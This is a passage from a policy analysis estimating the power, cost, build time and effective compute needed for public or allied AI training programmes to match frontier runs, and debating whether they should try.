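These figures are capacities, whereas Berg and Ho's figure is closer to average use. Epoch AI reports that cooling and other infrastructure add 20 to 50 per cent, and that average consumption is typically 60 to 80 per cent of capacity. On Colossus 2's hardware, the project would therefore use between 16 and 27 gigawatts on average. Later chips will need less power. Epoch AI estimates 3.7 million H100-equivalents and 1,632 megawatts for Meta's planned Hyperion site. If both estimates describe the same stage of construction, the project would use about 9 to 14 gigawatts on average with similar hardware.

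So 7.4 gigawatts is probably too low, and the true figure may be about twice that. Berg and Ho point out that the United States already had plans to install 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired generation in 2027, which would cover their figure but not 14 gigawatts. They put the cost of the generators at about 8 billion dollars, and doubling it would still take only a small part of one year's budget. Getting that much power to one place would be harder than paying for it. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that all American AI data centres together will need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027.

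### Time to build

Epoch AI estimates that companies can build a gigawatt-scale data centre in about 2.1 years. At that speed, a project that broke ground in July 2025, when Berg and Ho published their estimate, would reach its first gigawatt in about August 2027. Epoch AI measures this time from the start of construction, so a public programme also has to allow time for choosing a site and awarding contracts.

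A single site for the whole project is even less likely by then. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If it kept growing at that rate from 1.5 million H100-equivalents in November 2026, it would reach 27 million around spring 2029. The five largest planned sites in Epoch AI's ranking total only 9.1 gigawatts of IT power.

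Berg and Ho expect government backing to speed up construction. They note that xAI built its first Colossus cluster in just over four months, when 16 months would have been impressive for a similar project. But power plants of more than 3 gigawatts have historically taken around five years to build, so the case for a 2027 run depends on the government using emergency powers to build plants faster or to redirect existing supply.

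Money can't remove every delay. Developers usually test their methods on a series of smaller runs before a large one, and they can't use a test's results until it finishes. Increasing training compute a thousandfold in two and a half years would leave little time for these tests.

The most reliable part of the estimate doesn't depend on new construction. Berg and Ho calculate that putting existing computing resources under one organisation would give the largest project four to five times as much compute. At their recent growth rate, frontier training runs grow by that much in about a year.

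### Pooling money between governments

Governments could also pool their budgets. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and leading AI companies to build shared clusters and train frontier models on them. He estimates what each generation of models would cost, in 2023 dollars:

| Generation | Final run | Training compute (FLOP) | Cluster | Size of cluster |
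|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | $10–100 million | 2 × 10²⁵ | $100 million–1 billion | 10,000 H100s, 10 MW |
| GPT-5 | $100 million–1 billion | 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ | $1–10 billion | 100,000 H100s, 100 MW |
| GPT-6 | $1–10 billion | 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ | $10–100 billion | 1 million H100s, 1 GW |
| GPT-7 | $10–100 billion | 2 × 10²⁹ | $100 billion–1 trillion | 10–30 million H100s, 3–8 GW |
| GPT-8 | $100 billion–1 trillion | 9 × 10²⁹ | over $1 trillion | 100 million H100s, 100 GW |

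The rows describe broad generations that OpenAI's products don't follow exactly, but the GPT-6 cluster looks realistic. In August 2026, Colossus 2 had 1.11 million H100-equivalents and 946 megawatts of power, and Epoch AI put its capital cost at 35.8 billion dollars. The power figure in the GPT-7 row has the same weakness as Berg and Ho's. At Colossus 2's ratio of power to compute, 10 to 30 million H100-equivalents would need 8 to 25 gigawatts of IT power.

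The costs in the table are the same whoever pays. The NAIRR plan's first instalment of 750 million dollars would buy a cluster in the GPT-4 row. Ten governments that each contributed the full 2.25 billion dollars could afford a cluster in the GPT-6 row, but not in the GPT-7 row. Pooling ten equal budgets makes the largest possible run ten times as large without buying any more compute in total. If the budgets stayed flat, though, the pooled programme's share of the frontier would fall to a single programme's starting share in about two years.

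Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven properties, separately from their costs. He puts the allied project first for being legitimate, safe, non-adversarial, peaceful and hard to misuse, second for security and last for feasibility. The national project comes first only for security, and the private one only for feasibility. These rankings are his own judgement, and he says researchers have not reached a consensus.

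An allied project would spread the debt among governments and bring in chipmaking equipment from the Netherlands, chips from Taiwan and researchers from Britain and Canada. It would also need rules on who makes decisions and who can use the models, and having more partners would give spies more opportunities. Belfield compares such a project to the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies shared costs under American leadership, and acknowledges that the F-35 became notorious for overruns.

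### Why equal compute does not mean equal capability

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same results with less compute. CNAS's *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024) estimated that this algorithmic progress halved the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance every eight to nine months, a reduction of about 2.7-fold each year. At that rate, training a model as capable as GPT-4 three years after its release would take about a twentieth of the original compute. The largest award in Britain's open-access call, about a tenth of GPT-4's training compute, could therefore be enough to train such a model.

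CNAS calculated that better algorithms and hardware together cut the cost of training a model to a fixed level of capability about 1,000-fold in five years. The rate of algorithmic progress it used would account for a factor of about 130, and chips that improve by 49 per cent a year would account for the remaining factor of about 7.

More recently, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, used prices from April 2024 to November 2025 to calculate the cost of running models on tests of science, mathematics and programming. Among models that offered the best results for their price, the cost of a given score fell five- to tenfold a year. To isolate algorithmic progress, they looked only at open-weight models, whose profit margins are small because many companies can offer them, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. This left an improvement of about threefold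 a year.

That figure doesn't apply directly to training because it includes distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger model's outputs. Distillation makes a capability cheaper to use, but someone must first pay to train the larger model.

Algorithmic progress doesn't close the gap with industry either, because companies benefit from it too. If both sides know the same methods, the progress cancels out of the ratio, as price-performance does. If companies keep a year's worth of methods secret, a 67-fold gap in compute becomes a 180-fold gap in effective compute. CNAS noted in 2024 that some leading laboratories were withholding details of their best models.

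It does shorten the delay before a programme can match an older frontier model. If frontier compute is R times the programme's and grows by a factor g each year, and algorithms improve by a factor h, the delay in years is

ln R / ln(g × h)

With R at 67, g at 5 and h at 2.7, the programme is about 1.6 years behind. Without algorithmic progress, it would be 2.6 years behind. A flat budget adds nearly six months to the delay each year. The formula can be too pessimistic for a focused team. For example, OpenAI spent about 23 times as much on research compute in 2024 as Z.ai did over a slightly later 12-month period. For that ratio, the formula gives a delay of 14 months, about twice the gap between Z.ai's best model and the leaders on cyber tasks, though Z.ai has probably increased its spending since.

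A programme also needs resources other than compute. A final training run depends on earlier experiments, which can cost more than the run itself, and on large amounts of text. A common rule of thumb sets training compute at six FLOP per parameter per token (a word or part of one), with about 20 tokens per parameter. By that rule, a 100-day run on the machines from the programme's first instalment would train a model with about a trillion parameters on 22 trillion tokens, and a run with ten times the compute would need about three times as much text. Berg and Ho note that GPT-4.5 took longer than expected and required much more human effort. To hire people who can do such work, a public body would have to compete with companies that pay them in shares.

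Training compute has become a weaker guide to capability because developers now improve models in other ways, such as reinforcement learning, which needs many more chip-hours per FLOP. Models also do better when they work on a problem for longer. Gundlach and colleagues found that about half of the measured progress on one test of graduate-level science was associated with higher spending on running the models. They estimate that running frontier models becomes 3 to 18 times as expensive each year, and report that OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running a version of its o3 model on a set of reasoning puzzles.

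A public programme would also need compute to run models. Running a model takes about two FLOP per parameter for each token. If 150,000 researchers each processed a million tokens a day with a model that used 100 billion parameters per token, they would need 3 × 10²² FLOP a day. At 10 per cent utilisation, that would occupy about 3,500 H100s, a small part of the 40,000 H100-equivalents from the first instalment. Researchers who used agents could easily process ten times as many tokens, which would occupy about 35,000 H100s and leave few for training.

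### Whether public compute should match the frontier

Comparing a public programme with a frontier training run only makes sense if the programme should be trying to train frontier models. Belfield argues that governments should train them, partly because of who would otherwise do it. If costs reach tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, universities and start-ups won't be able to afford it, and the choice will be between a few companies, one government and a group of governments. He thinks companies lack the legitimacy to make decisions that could affect everyone, and that competition pushes them to release models too quickly. On this view, a programme that can't reach the frontier leaves those decisions to companies, however many researchers it supports.

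Governments can influence how companies build frontier models without owning one. Belfield proposes that regulators review large training runs in advance, and that government institutes get direct access to test the resulting models. Testing a company's model requires access and enough chips to run it, which costs far less than training a rival. Belfield also ranks a national project last for avoiding conflict and misuse, and accepts that his case weakens if algorithms improve enough to make huge clusters unnecessary.

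The opposing view is that a public programme should let more people do research, which was the NAIRR's stated aim, or fund work that companies neglect because it won't make money. Even the 2024 estimate's author, whose figure was corrected earlier, concluded that the money would do most good in such neglected research. The best argument for this view is that a single large run would displace many smaller projects. Training GPT-4 on Isambard-AI would take 14.7 million GPU-hours, enough for 1,470 projects of 10,000 hours each. The programme would get a model that companies had surpassed years earlier, and many of the displaced projects might never happen without public compute.

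Supporters of a frontier programme can reply that research on small models may miss the most important abilities and dangers. Some appear first in the largest systems, and a researcher working 1.6 years behind will study them after the public has started using those systems. Outside researchers also depend on companies for access, and a company can withhold a model or change the terms for examining it. Neglected research isn't always cheap either, because a university team testing a new way to make large models safer may need a large model to test it on.

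This last objection is a good reason to give some projects much more compute than the average, but it doesn't require matching OpenAI. A team studying how training affects a model's behaviour could learn a lot from several runs at a tenth of GPT-4's compute, and many other experiments can start from open-weight models. For a programme with this aim, it is more useful to compare the largest award with the compute such experiments need, and to count the good applications the programme has to turn down. The case for matching the frontier is stronger if the government needs a model it controls, for instance for secret work it can't trust to a company, but its budget would then have to grow with industry's.
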